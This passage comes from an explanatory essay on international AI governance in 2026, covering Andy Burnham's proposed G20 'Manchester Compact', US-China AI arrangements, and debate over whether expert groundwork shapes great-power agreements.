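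The next day Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and had it published. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He drew some of his material from the institute's measurements. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that UK AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and later in under five.

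The prime minister cited a specialist body's findings on the day he acted, which is about as direct as evidence of influence gets. But several other things were pushing him the same way. The week before, a cyber-attack that he believed was AI-enabled had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, the day before the date on the letter. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he had already promised in September to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a global agreement. So the letter probably affected how urgent and specific his warning was more than his plan for an agreement.

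It also didn't produce a British law on frontier AI. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek an international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation at home. The institute had helped move AI up its own government's agenda, but the government's plan now depended on other countries.

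### What would the Manchester Compact need?

Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He has proposed four principles:

- People can control AI systems, notice when something goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
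- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The Prime Minister's Office says UK AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. The leaders would then agree the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, the dates given in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham has admitted that the world can't wait that long to act.

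The compact is only an intention for now. Few people know what form it would take, according to a Politico analysis summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Britain was likely to avoid any big move in Miami and begin private talks instead. One person familiar with the discussions suggested something like a "coalition of the willing", and another said success would be a huge victory for middle powers.

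Working through the G20 doesn't fit very well with building a coalition of the willing. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a compact or remove any terms that would significantly constrain it. A coalition of the willing could agree stricter terms, but it would probably leave out one or both of the countries where nearly all frontier developers are based. Burnham's first principle is easy to sign because it doesn't specify what a developer must do. The principle on independent checks could matter more, since a version that guaranteed access to models would require American companies to give access that they don't already give everywhere.

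### What the great powers agreed without them

The United States and China have started their own process. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Reuters. Earlier, in November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. No middle power was a party to either agreement.

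Within days of the September summit, Trump also signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force. Four of the six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) did not join the Paris Declaration six weeks later.

Earlier summits may have influenced these arrangements indirectly. All six companies in the White House accord had signed the Seoul commitments, so they were used to making promises about risk. If American and Chinese officials do share ways to test models, they might borrow methods that other countries developed. But auditors and board committees are ordinary parts of American corporate governance, and two nuclear powers probably didn't need the Bletchley summit to think of a hotline. Showing that the summits influenced these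 arrangements would require a draft, a proposal or an official's account that connects them.

### Does the groundwork matter when a crisis comes?

Supporters of summits can fairly reply that groundwork often looks useless until governments need it. Politico compares Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's G20 summit in London in 2009, after the financial crisis. Leaders there created an international financial watchdog, the Financial Stability Board, by giving the Financial Stability Forum, which had existed since 1999, more members and a wider mandate. If a serious AI accident made leaders want common rules within weeks, they would probably also start with existing tests, definitions and networks.

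On this view, it doesn't matter much that the Singapore Consensus has changed no laws yet, because preparing takes few resources and experts who already know each other can work faster in an emergency. A small example is the September call, which came about two months after the Hugging Face breach and could refer to independent testing as something governments already knew how to do.

The financial comparison is also limited because the United States wanted an international response in 2009. In climate policy, excellent scientific groundwork did not bind the United States when it objected to the cost. Since 1990 a UN panel has produced scientific reports with far more authors and government involvement than the AI report. These reports helped governments negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, but the United States never ratified it and has left the later Paris Agreement twice.

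The events of 2026 further support this objection. The summer's incidents were alarming enough to create an opening, and the White House used it to make a voluntary deal with American companies and talk to China. Twenty other countries wrote a statement. A worse crisis might lead to something different, particularly if the damage crossed borders and Washington needed help to contain it. But the record so far suggests that expert groundwork does little to make a great power want an agreement, though it can affect the details once the power wants one, much as the seismologists' work did with the test ban.

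### Who is missing?

Most countries have had no part in much of this work. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Kenya was the only African country in the original network of institutes. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that dependence on American and Chinese technology also limits other countries' ability to shape standards. It describes a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that proposed linking existing initiatives. This might give these countries a stronger collective position but would not reduce the lead of the United States and China.

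The exclusion is unfair, and it also makes the science worse. The joint test in ten languages included Swahili, which a network without Kenya might not have tested. A model that refuses to help with a crime in English but agrees in another language endangers everyone, because a criminal can use a translator.

Leaving countries out of the network also gives China an opening. In July 2026 Xi offered to work with African, Latin American and Southeast Asian countries through a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO* (2026) says many see it as a rival to US-led efforts. A government that the network has never invited has little reason to prefer the network's standards, especially if Beijing also offers technology and training. Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, and the signatories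 of the September call want trusted testing to be available in every region, but neither has said who would pay for it.

A small group can agree on something demanding, but other countries may ignore it. As the later summits showed, expanding the group to ninety lets it claim to speak for much of the world, but only about things that hardly anyone opposes. The test-ban experts dealt with this trade-off by keeping the technical group open to any country that wanted to contribute, while governments negotiated the limits separately. The network of institutes could do the same fairly easily, because a country can join a joint test without its government agreeing with the others about regulation.
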